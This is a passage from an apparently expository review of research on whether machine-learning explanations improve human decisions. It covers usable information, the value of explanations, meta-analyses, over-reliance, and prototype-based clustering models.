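Xu and colleagues also prove that analysts can estimate usable information from data. For rule sets that aren't too complex, their limit on the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many cases cuts the limit to about a tenth. Choosing $\mathcal{F}$ is harder. Xu and colleagues use classes of statistical models, such as linear functions or neural networks, but nobody has a list of the rules a radiologist can apply. Their definition also requires that the observer can ignore a signal, so usable information is never negative. But some of the radiologists' judgements got worse after they saw the model's output. This can happen because usable information measures what the best rule a radiologist can apply would achieve,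 and she may be using a worse one.

Guo and colleagues describe two simple ways a decision-maker can fall short of the ideal. One person perceives a noisy version of the inputs, as when a radiologist glances at a scan and misses a nodule. An explanation that highlights a patch of the scan can bring what she perceives closer to what the scan shows. Another person has the right beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps because she is in a hurry. An explanation can help her judge whether the model's output is likely to be correct, and she can rely on it more when it is.

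### When the person does not know what the inputs mean

The ideal reasoner also knows, before she sees any case, how every combination of inputs relates to the outcome, so she gains nothing from the model. No doctor knows all these relations. A trained model's output depends on its designers' choices, the new case and the training data. A doctor with the case in front of her can still lack what the training data could teach her, such as how thousands of earlier patients fared. Lipton's hope that people could learn from the patterns a model has extracted is therefore coherent for anyone but an ideal reasoner, and they would mainly be learning what the training data contained.

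An output gives only the model's conclusion for one case. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) discusses a model that tries to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, and an explanation that highlights the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Paid writers had invented the fake reviews, which were about hotels in Chicago. People who make up a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or the neighbourhood, and may name the city instead. Someone reading the review can already see the word, but the highlight shows her that it matters. If she works out why, she can use the idea on later reviews without the model.

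She could in principle learn the same thing from outputs alone by comparing the model's labels for thousands of reviews with and without the word. An explanation saves her that work, and she might never have thought to test that word.

A person who knows too little can't benefit from an explanation, though. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. A model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights "basketball". The alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with this label, but it can't tell whether the connection is right, so it can do no better than follow the output.

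Chen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose a person sees the model's label for a case and then an explanation that a program has computed from the model alone. Without some knowledge of the task, the explanation can't improve her judgement of the true label or of whether the model is wrong, beyond what the label has already done. Once the inputs and the model are fixed, such an explanation has no further connection with the truth. Her own knowledge has to supply that connection. (Chen and colleagues call this knowledge "intuitions", and count anything relevant to the task, including beliefs that turn out to be false.)

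The theorem also assumes that the output is the best prediction the model could have made, which is not always true. In the mishandled-sample example, the model gave all 100 patients a score of 0.7, although 60% of one group and 80% of the other were ill. The reason for the score differs between the two groups, so someone without medical training could improve on the score just by counting how often each reason goes with illness.

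Proposition 1 describes an ideal reasoner who has nothing left to learn from an explanation, while Chen and colleagues' theorem describes an alien who lacks the knowledge to judge one. The people who stand to gain from an explanation are between these extremes, like the doctor who knew about the samples but not the reason for each score. Developers can still help people who know little about the task by telling them directly how likely the output is to be right. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such estimates as explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the estimates with explanations, for example by telling users that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

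Chen and colleagues ran experiments in which they controlled the model's apparent output. They found that participants agreed with the model's labels more often when the cues that participants' knowledge depended on had been removed. Participants also agreed more often when the explanation matched what they already believed. Both findings are about agreement, and people can agree with a wrong label. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiments don't directly confirm their theorems. But the results do suggest that the same explanation can affect people differently depending on what they know.

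### Information about the case, the model and the world

Chen and colleagues use three functions to describe what someone can understand about a model's task. The first gives the true label for every input, the second gives the label the model returns, and the third marks the model's errors, where the two labels differ. They reviewed 32 papers that measured people's understanding in experiments, and every measure they found concerned at least one of these functions.

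It helps a decision-maker to divide the truth further into the case, meaning the answer for the patient in front of her, and the world, meaning the general relation between inputs and outcomes. An explanation can then inform her about the case, the model or the world. Chen and colleagues mostly analyse one case at a time and treat lasting changes in a person's knowledge separately.

| Information about | What she can do better | How to test it |
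|---|---|---|
| The case | Judge whether this patient is ill | Score her decisions with and without the explanation |
| The model | Predict what the model will return, or when it will be wrong | Ask her to guess its output for new inputs, or to pick out its errors |
| The world | Judge new patients on her own | Take the model away and score her on cases she hasn't seen |

An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The alien would learn to predict some of the model's labels from highlighted words without getting better at sorting articles. A highlighted nodule might help a radiologist with one patient, but she would learn nothing about the disease from it because she already knew what nodules mean.

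Information about the model often matters because it leads to information about the case. If there are only two possible labels, anyone who knows the output and whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. In the mishandled-sample example, the explanation that the score rests on the lab value is a fact about the model and wouldn't change any treatment by itself. But a doctor who also knows that the clinic mishandled this patient's sample can infer that the patient is probably well.

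Chen and colleagues describe two checks a person can make with this sort of information. She can check whether the model relies on relevant facts, and distrust a prediction of reoffending that depends on race. She can also check whether it uses a relevant fact in the right way. If she believes education makes reoffending less likely, she should doubt a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated.

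These checks can work against learning about the world. A reader who is sure that the name of a city has nothing to do with honesty will take the highlighted "Chicago" as a sign that the model is wrong. Another reader will wonder whether she has missed something, and may arrive at the theory about invented stays. The highlight doesn't show which of them is right. All the fakes were about Chicago hotels, so the highlight may partly reflect how researchers collected the reviews, and the second reader's theory might fail on reviews from Boston. Checking her theory would take evidence from outside the model.

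Different people also need different kinds of information. Chen and colleagues note that doctors and judges mainly want to get closer to the truth about the case. An applicant who wants to appeal a loan refusal may care more about how the lender's model works and whether it made a mistake. Developers look for errors so they can change the model, and auditors want to know whether it complies with the law. Calling an explanation "informative" is therefore incomplete without specifying whom it informs and about what.

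### Measuring an explanation's value

Guo and colleagues turn the value of information into three quantities that researchers can estimate for a particular decision. The first is the theoretic value, the most that anyone could gain from the details of individual cases:

$$R(X) - R(\varnothing)$$

They estimate the theoretic value for the biopsy decision using hospital data that link chest X-rays to blood tests. The disease is heart dysfunction, and the blood tests are a proxy for who has it. Doing nothing is worth 0.5 in this version, and the other payoffs are unchanged. The theoretic value is about 0.12, or roughly 25% of what an ideal reasoner would earn by making the same choice for every patient.

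Estimating $R(X)$ takes some care because no two X-rays are identical. A reasoner who memorized every image and its outcome would get every case in the dataset right but learn nothing that applied to the next patient. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar images, and accept a grouping only if it works nearly as well on patients left out of the calculation.

The human-complementary value is what remains after accounting for the decisions people already make. With $A^H$ for those decisions,

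$$R(X) - R(A^H)$$

As before, the second term is the value an ideal reasoner could achieve from the decisions alone, which is again about 0.12 in the biopsy example. Guo and colleagues reconstructed these decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiology reports, rather than using doctors' actual biopsy decisions. Since the two values are almost equal, the reconstructed decisions are worth very little under these payoffs, but this may reflect the crudeness of the rule more than the skill of radiologists.

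Researchers measure the behavioural value by randomly assigning people to see the output and inputs either with or without the explanation. The value is the average utility of the group with the explanation minus that of the group without it, so it is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can exceed the theoretic value if the people without explanations did worse than someone who always takes the same action. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants how common each state is might have helped them as much as the explanation did.

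In the mishandled-sample example, suppose the lab values and scans contain no useful information beyond what the table uses. The theoretic value for the 100 patients is 84 − 70 = 14 correct decisions. A doctor who makes the best use of the score and her knowledge of the samples gets 72 right, so the human-complementary value is 84 − 72 = 12. If she gets 78 right after a program starts giving her the reason, the behavioural value is 78 − 72 = 6, which is half of the human-complementary value.

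The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation, because its formula contains no $Z$. A careful list of rules and a random set of highlighted pixels therefore have the same theoretic value for the same decision. Guo and colleagues defend this as "a feature, not a bug", because researchers should check whether a task leaves room for any explanation to help before testing one. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* makes the same point about upper bounds, which depend on the task, not the method.

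This is a sensible way to choose tasks. If knowing the details of each case would barely improve anyone's decisions, an experiment that finds no benefit reveals little about the explanation. But the name "theoretic value of explanation" is misleading, because the quantity is a ceiling on what any explanation could achieve, and a high figure is no evidence for a particular method. The ceiling can also be too low if the person knows things that aren't in the recorded inputs. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the person's unaided decisions to $X$ in that case.

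To compare methods, they split the theoretic value in two. One part, $R(Z) - R(\varnothing)$, is what an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone. The rest, $R(X) - R(Z)$, is what she could gain only by going back to the inputs. They compared four methods for the biopsy decision. LIME and SHAP both score how much each part of the input affected the output. The other two methods show a similar earlier case, either the nearest one that the model gave the same label or the nearest one that it gave a different label. On their own, the similar cases were worth more than the scores, but all four methods were worth far less than the inputs.

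An explanation can score well in this comparison by revealing the output, which the decision-maker already has. The reason in the mishandled-sample example would score badly because it had no value until the doctor combined it with what she knew. Guo and colleagues warn that the ranking may not match how useful the methods are in practice. If a group's decisions reflect what its members know, a better test is how much the explanation adds to those decisions, $R(A^H \cup Z) - R(A^H)$. For the doctor, this is 84 − 72 = 12, the full human-complementary value. Guo and colleagues calculate the same quantities for two earlier experiments with people and for a simulated audit of a language model.

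All these measures assume that the utility function captures what the decision-maker cares about, and an explanation can reveal that it doesn't. A reader commenting on Hullman's post about explainable AI imagines a system that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The advice may be accurate, but if the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, some students would enrol anyway out of indignation. Their decisions would then be worse on a scale that counts only regret. Hullman agrees in her reply that a fuller account should cover cases like this, where the analyst may have specified the decision problem wrongly.

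## Whether explanations improve people's decisions in experiments

An experiment can isolate how much an explanation improves people's decisions only if the comparison group sees the same model output without the explanation. Many experiments on people and models make a looser comparison, which makes their results harder to average.

### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored people in more than one way, so they yielded 370 comparisons. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the model alone, and people with the model.

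The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices, so the researchers needed a common scale. They used Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores and makes a small correction for sample size:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with the model} - \text{average at the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People working with a model did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but they did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of 0.23. Explanations made little difference to either result.

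| | Comparisons | Against people alone | Against the better of people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without one | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less effort into explanations, but the table only weakly supports that advice. Its two rows pool experiments with different tasks and models, and those differences could hide the effect of a useful explanation. Neither column compares people who saw an output with an explanation to people who saw the same output without one. The results also varied far more between experiments than chance would produce, so explanations may help in some tasks and hurt in others.

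*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks. The experiments, which had 7,706 participants, compared model outputs accompanied by explanations with outputs alone. On average, adding explanations improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average may overstate the benefit. The type of explanation (input weights, examples, or a change to the input that would alter the output) did not significantly account for the differences between studies.

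### What the comparison group saw

Reviews of research with doctors give different impressions of how often explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 34 studies that measured the effect of explainable AI on clinical decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnoses. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, 5 of 13 studies found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect, and two found that doctors did worse with explanations than with unexplained assistance.

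Part of this gap probably comes from the comparison group. Most of the imaging studies compared doctors' accuracy before and after they received help. In one of them, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with a system that highlighted parts of the image. Those six points combine the effect of the output with the effect of the highlights, and the output might have produced all of them. (Counting studies this way also gives a tiny gain as much weight as a large one.)

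An early experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), separated the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions. Participants chose between two possible answers with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations had no specific benefit.

Some experiments do find that explanations help even after accounting for the output. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes people without medical training interpreting radiology reports. Their final answers matched the experts' more often when they had an explanation, in an analysis that also accounted for whether the system's prediction was correct. The theory of usable information would predict gains for readers like these, who have the report but can't learn much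 from it without help.

### Fake reviews and random highlights

Even with the right comparison group, an explanation can improve people's decisions without informing them. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that Lai and Tan published in 2019, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. One group saw a heatmap that highlighted words by how much they affected the model's output, as calculated by LIME. Another group saw the two most similar reviews, and a third saw a heatmap that highlighted words at random. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data in their work on the value of explanations.

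| Explanation | Change in share of correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

People shown random highlights gained seven points, compared with ten for people shown real ones. If the comparison group also saw the model's prediction, as the definition of behavioural value requires, the prediction can't account for either gain. The seven-point gain can't come from information in the highlights either, because random highlights contain none. The three-point difference is the best estimate of how much the choice of highlighted words contributed, but the intervals overlap enough that the true difference may be zero.

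One possible reason is that highlights of any kind make the model look more credible, so people follow it more often. This raises accuracy whenever the model is more accurate than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues describe another experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the model was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. At those rates, someone who adopts the model's answer on a random tenth of the reviews, instead of judging them herself, gains 1.8 percentage points. Adopting it on a further 39% would produce the whole seven-point gain without her learning anything about any review.

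Random highlights might also slow people down and make them read more carefully. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, a positive behavioural value does not show that an explanation is informative. An ideal reasoner would ignore random highlights, so a gain from them means that people weren't already making the best use of the review and the prediction. To attribute a gain to an explanation's content, researchers need a control group that sees something equally impressive with no content, like the placebo in a drug trial.

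The other experiment in the re-analysis produced almost no gain. In 2021, Bansal led a study in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The researchers tested four kinds of explanation: some written by human experts, some for the model's preferred label, some for both labels, and an adaptive kind that switched between one label and two. The comparison group saw the model's confidence, which already gave them some idea of when to doubt the model. Across the four kinds of explanation and two products, the effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one.

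Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to what people already knew. In the deception task, unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the sentiment task, the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, except for the explanation for the preferred label on book reviews. They argue that calculating the added information beforehand would have given researchers reason not to expect a benefit.

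This is persuasive about the sentiment task, because a reader who can already see that a review is positive gains little from a program that highlights "wonderful". It is less persuasive about the deception task, where the random heatmap did nearly as well as the real one. The calculation may identify tasks in which people have room to improve, but it can't show that they improved by using the information in the explanation. We also don't yet know how well the method predicts new experiments, because it was applied to only two tasks whose results were already known. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first and then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. The house-price experiment is some evidence for that approach, since explanations helped more when they highlighted facts that earlier guessers had missed.

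### Understanding the model and missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

The researchers varied whether the model used two or eight facts about each apartment, and whether participants saw the weight on every fact or none of the model's workings. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave identical predictions, after rounding, for every apartment in the experiment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented, not from what it predicted.

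In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and saw the true price of each after guessing. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, a participant guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave her own estimate of the price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $g$ her guess at it and $e$ her own estimate, the researchers measured

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - g| \qquad\qquad \text{deviation} = |m - e|$$

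A participant who accurately guesses what the model will predict shows that she understands it. On ordinary apartments, it was usually wise for participants to keep their own estimates close to the model's, because the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. For those two, an estimate far from the model's was a sign that the participant had noticed the mistake.

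People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model than people who saw no workings. By the three tests described earlier, seeing the simple model's weights taught people about the model but didn't improve their judgement of the case.

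The second experiment lowered the prices to typical American levels and produced much the same results. In the third, participants estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the prediction. Someone who first says \$800,000, sees a prediction of \$1 million and settles on \$900,000 has moved halfway. Participants moved about as far towards the predictions of the simple transparent model as towards those of the complex hidden one. Those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment before a table of numbers distracted them.

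The fourth experiment tested that idea by repeating the original procedure and showing some participants a note that an apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but the note essentially eliminated this difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that transparency can overload people with information, so that they overlook something odd about the case.

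The weights in these experiments are the same for every apartment, so the results may not show how people would use an explanation tailored to one case, such as a highlighted patch on a scan. The model was also linear, and the participants had no particular expertise in property. A professional valuer might notice an extra bathroom without help. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against assuming that more detail about a model can only help.

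### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. Accuracy can conceal it, because the same habit also leads people to follow the model when it is right. Where a person's initial judgement and the model's output can each be right or wrong, the number of correct final answers is roughly

$$\text{both right} + r_m \times \text{only the model right} + r_p \times \text{only the person right}$$

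Here $r_m$ is how often the decision-maker adopts the model's answer when only the model is right, and $r_p$ is how often she keeps her own when only she is right. An informative explanation would ideally raise both, while a merely persuasive one raises $r_m$ and lowers $r_p$.

With model B from the earlier example, both were right in 65 of 100 cases, only the model in 20 and only the person in 15. If $r_m$ is 0.5 and $r_p$ is 0.8, she gets 87 right. If an explanation then makes her more trusting, so that $r_m$ rises to 0.65 and $r_p$ falls to 0.6, she still gets 87 right. An experiment that measures only accuracy will find no effect, although she now makes different mistakes. With model A, which is never wrong when they disagree, the same explanation would raise her score from 85 to 86.5. The better the model is relative to the person, the more a merely persuasive explanation improves accuracy,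 and the harder it is to tell from an informative one by accuracy alone.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment with an assistant that explains a model's outputs in conversation. Participants who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, were more willing to adopt correct advice but less likely to stand by their own correct judgements, and the two tendencies offset each other. The researchers conclude that better understanding, higher trust and a sense that the explanations were useful partly account for the increase in over-reliance. These are correlations between participants, so they don't prove that trust caused the mistakes. However, participants who scored higher on an objective measure of how well they understood the inputs relied on the system more and also made better decisions.

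Measuring trust is therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust. More trust helps only if the system's advice is reliable in the cases where people follow it. Sometimes an explanation is most useful when it reduces trust. In two of the medical studies covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians trusted a system less when it explained incorrect advice, perhaps because a bad reason can be easier to recognise than a bad answer.

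### Learning from outcomes

People may also need time to learn how useful an explanation is. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to see what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

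An explanation can be useful because people have learned how reliable similar explanations are. In the mishandled-sample example, someone with no medical training could learn which stated reasons to trust, but only if she found out which patients were ill.

The re-analysis fits this account. People who had explanations but no feedback did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the model ($g = -0.31$). When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was $+0.30$. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. In the three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned over time to follow a better-performing model only when they had informative signals.

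The positive estimate rests on 24 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those offering it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues reused the earlier coding of which comparisons included explanations, yet they count 172 such comparisons where Vaccaro and colleagues list 142. The finding is best treated as a good reason to run an experiment that varies explanations and feedback together.

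Feedback isn't always enough either. Participants in the first apartment experiment saw ten true prices during practice, but those who could see the model's weights still missed its mistakes on the unusual apartments. The practice prices showed them how the model usually performed, but they needed a sign that these apartments were different.

### Whether people must be able to check the answer

Explanations rarely lead people and models to do better together than either does alone. To account for this, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2024) argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the decision-maker verify the model's recommendation.

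If a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number, most people have to trust it. If it adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can check the answer with a pencil, and a wrong answer could not have a valid proof. Most explanations of trained models don't let people verify the output this way. A list of the words that made a model label a review "fake" shows how the model reached its label, but a genuine review could contain all of those words.

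Guo and colleagues reject verifiability as a requirement. They argue that it matches usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the state, and that requiring it ignores how explanations, predictions and inputs may be related. A signal that carries little information about the state can still help people make better use of what they know. Their example is a summary of the model's accuracy that is the same for every case. It doesn't verify any recommendation, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, people may rely on their own information instead.

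Logically, they are right. In the mishandled-sample example, the reason for a score improved the doctor's decisions even though it didn't let her verify the diagnosis. The note in the fourth apartment experiment is a similar, real example. It showed people where to be careful, which was enough to remove the disadvantage of seeing the weights, without revealing an apartment's price or proving the prediction wrong.

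Fok and Weld's claim is more accurate as a description of past experiments. Participants judging hotel reviews or apartment prices seldom have private knowledge like the doctor's, and most never find out whether they were right. Without such knowledge or feedback, they have few ways to benefit from an explanation other than using it to check the answer directly. The two sides could settle much of the disagreement by testing explanations on people who know something relevant that the model doesn't, and measuring whether those who can't check the answer still make better decisions.

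### Explaining more than one answer

An explanation of a model's answer presents one side of the case. Under Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", a program would instead set out the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The person would have to weigh the evidence herself, rather than accept a recommendation and treat the explanation as reassurance.

The sentiment experiment tested part of this idea by explaining both labels. Compared with showing the model's confidence, this made no difference for book reviews and lowered accuracy by two points for beer reviews, with an interval from −3 to −1. The adaptive version raised accuracy by at most one point. This was a hard test for explanations because people could judge the sentiment of most reviews without help and could also follow the model's prediction. The result is weak evidence about how explanations would affect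 a doctor choosing between two diagnoses without a recommendation.

Removing the recommendation also prevents people from benefiting by following the model when it is better at the task than they are. In the deception task, Guo and colleagues estimate that an ideal reasoner who saw only the heatmap, or only the similar reviews, could obtain 40% to 50% of the theoretic value. Some of that may come from clues to the model's label, which a real person would have to work out.

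A less drastic option is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them anything from the model. In the apartment experiment that did this, people corrected more of the model's mistakes, although this improvement appears only when comparing separate experiments.

### Explanations from language models

Most of the experiments described so far used models that return a label or a number, with a separate program to explain it. A language model can write its reasons in the same fluent prose as its answer, so people may find it harder to distinguish the reasons from the answer.

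The newest pooled results concern generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for experiments, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 peer-reviewed papers and 1,955 comparisons. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 on the same scale as before. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The overall pattern is nearly the same as in the 2024 analysis, although almost all the studies are new.

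People gained more over working alone when the AI provided an explanation ($p = 0.002$), whereas the earlier analysis had found no significant difference. This may mean that written reasons are more useful than heatmaps and weighted inputs. However, the researchers tested many characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these analyses as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may also have used better systems or different tasks. Because the baseline is again people working alone, the extra gain could also come from people following a strong system more readily. People did gain more when the AI was better than they were.

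The data may also contain errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different developer checked others. They acknowledge that the human checks covered few papers and that different models may make the same mistakes.

These results can't show whether written explanations raise people's confidence more than their accuracy, because the analysis leaves out papers that measured only how people felt about using a system. One reason for concern is that in the experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's suggested answers and explanations made people more accurate overall, but not significantly where the model was wrong. The explanations came with the answers, so the gain can't be credited to the explanations alone.

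A counterpart to the random heatmap would help separate persuading from informing. Researchers could have a language model write equally fluent reasons for answers chosen regardless of whether they are correct, then compare people who see those reasons with people who see only the answers. If the reasons raised people's confidence equally for right and wrong answers, they would be persuading people without informing them.

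## Explaining with typical cases, distinguishing features and rules

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers took a model built for prediction and added explanations afterwards. Around 2015, the computer scientist Been Kim and her colleagues instead designed models for people to read, and used the readable parts to fit the data.

These are mainly clustering models, which group similar unlabelled cases. They have no true labels to predict, so they don't explain a supervised model's outputs. They are relevant here because their purpose is to inform a person, which is why Lipton cites one of them. Lipton also notes that people sometimes train a supervised model when they really want to explore the data, with the labels only as a rough guide.

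### Prototypes and the features that matter

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) draws on how experienced people make decisions. Skilled decision-makers in the fire service, for example, match a new situation to typical cases in which certain actions usually work. The model therefore describes each cluster by a prototype, a real case chosen to represent the others, and by the features that matter for that cluster. In a collection of recipes, one cluster had "Generic chili recipe" as its prototype, and its important features were beer, chili powder and tomato. The prototype also contains garlic and salt, but other recipes in the cluster may not.

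The model assumes that every case copies its features from one or more prototypes. For each feature of a cluster, it gives every possible value $v$ a weight:

$$g(v) = \begin{cases} \lambda(1+c) & \text{if the feature is important and } v \text{ is the prototype's value} \\ \lambda & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before the model sees any data, the expected probability of a value is its weight divided by the total weight of all values. Kim and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$ in an example with cartoon faces. If a feature such as colour has three possible values and is important to the cluster, the prototype's colour has a probability of 51/53, or about 96%. If colour is unimportant, each colour has a probability of one third.

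The fitting algorithm starts from random guesses. It then repeatedly redraws the cluster assignments, the prototypes and the important features, each based on the current guesses about the others. Learning all three together favours clusters that a real case can represent well. If an analyst formed the clusters first and then looked for a typical member of each, some clusters might not have one.

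This extra structure did not seem to make the clusters less useful for prediction. A standard classifier that used the cluster memberships to recognise handwritten digits was right about 77% of the time with 70 examples of each digit. It was right 76% of the time on the full dataset when it used clusters from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a common method that describes each cluster by the probabilities of its features.

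To test whether people understood the clusters, Kim and colleagues asked 24 participants to sort 16 recipes each. Participants saw only a recipe's ingredients and chose which of four to six clusters it belonged to. For eight recipes, the description of each cluster listed the ingredients of its prototype recipe, without the recipe's name. For the other eight, it listed the cluster's most probable ingredients according to LDA. The researchers matched the lengths of the lists, and half the participants saw the LDA questions first.

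Participants answered about 165 of 192 questions correctly (85.9%) with prototypes and about 137 of 192 (71.3%) with LDA. They took about 32 seconds per question with either method. They did not significantly prefer either method in the questionnaire, so they apparently hadn't noticed that they did better with prototypes. This is another reason not to judge explanations by asking people which they like.

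The difference in accuracy is large, but the reported test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 384 answers as independent, even though each person gave 16 of them. The evidence may therefore be weaker than reported. The experiment compared a typical case with a list of probable ingredients. It did not test the other half of the model's explanation, the important features, because the researchers left those unmarked.

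A prototype may have helped because its ingredients belong together in a real dish. Someone who sees beer, cumin and meat on the same list can recognise chili and use what she knows about it to sort the next recipe. A person who had never cooked would presumably gain less. The task tested whether people understood the clusters, but not whether they could use them to make a better decision.

### Letting people change the clusters

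There is often more than one good way to cluster the same data. A shop could group its customers by what they buy or by where they live, and both groupings might fit its records equally well. If the shop already organises its sales staff by region, grouping by where customers live is more useful, but nothing in the purchase records shows this.

*iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015), which Lipton cites, made the Bayesian Case Model interactive so that users could supply this kind of knowledge. Users can mark a feature as important or unimportant, or choose a different case as the prototype. They also state whether they are "somewhat" or "very" confident in each change.

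If the user is very confident that a feature matters, the program fixes that choice and refits the clusters around it. If she is only somewhat confident, the program raises the starting probability that the feature matters, which the data can still outweigh. When her choice conflicts with the data, the program displays a message about the conflict. For a low-confidence change, the message includes a suggestion to repeat it with high confidence if she feels strongly. She doesn't need to know any statistics because both her input and the program's output take the form of cases and features.

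In the main experiment, 24 people worked with drawings that differed in shape, pattern and sometimes colour. The researchers built each set of drawings so that several clusterings were equally good by the model's measure. Participants first said how they wanted to group the drawings, then saw the original model's clusters and rated how well these matched the grouping they wanted. They then adjusted the clusters and rated the match again.

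Kim and colleagues report significantly better agreement in all eight conditions, but they give test statistics, all about 6.1, instead of average ratings. The test they describe, a signed-rank test on pairs of ratings, can't produce a value above about 4.9 with 24 pairs, so readers can learn little from these figures about the size of the improvement. Some improvement was also to be expected, because participants could keep adjusting the clusters until they were satisfied. The experiment shows that the controls work, but most of the information went from the person to the model.

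A pilot study with three teachers of introductory Python programming comes closer to informing a decision. The teachers had to write a grading rubric and useful comments for students. They saw the students' programs raw, tidied so that variables with the same behaviour had the same name, or tidied and grouped into interactive clusters. They said the clusters let them give feedback on more of the submissions, and one liked being able to select a keyword and see how common it was. But even one program that didn't fit its cluster confused them, and they wanted to work with the structure of the code instead of individual keywords.

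A larger study appears in Kim's doctoral thesis. Kim (2015), in *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 teachers to explore 554 student solutions in preparation for a homework review session. One assignment was to multiply two lists of numbers item by item and add up the results. Some students used a loop, others did it in one line, and some first checked that the lists were the same length. The teachers had ten minutes per assignment to list all the approaches they could find. (Kim told them not to group or grade the solutions.)

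Each teacher used the interactive version for some assignments and the original model for others. The original had a button that showed a different, ready-made clustering, so it was a stronger comparison than a fixed display. Teachers said the interactive version was better for exploring the full range of solutions ($p < 0.001$), and they agreed that changing the prototypes and important features had helped, but they didn't report seeing significantly more types of solution with it ($p = 0.35$).

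These results are all survey answers. Kim does not report how many approaches the teachers listed or whether they missed any, which could have directly measured what they learned. The teachers' comments suggest that this matters, because a good prototype can save a teacher time but may also discourage her from looking for solutions it doesn't represent. One teacher liked being able to pull out representative solutions and skim the rest for small differences. Another said that the original model "forced" her to read the code properly instead of skimming it, and a third had fewer insights with the original model but was surer of them.

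### Features that leave a gap

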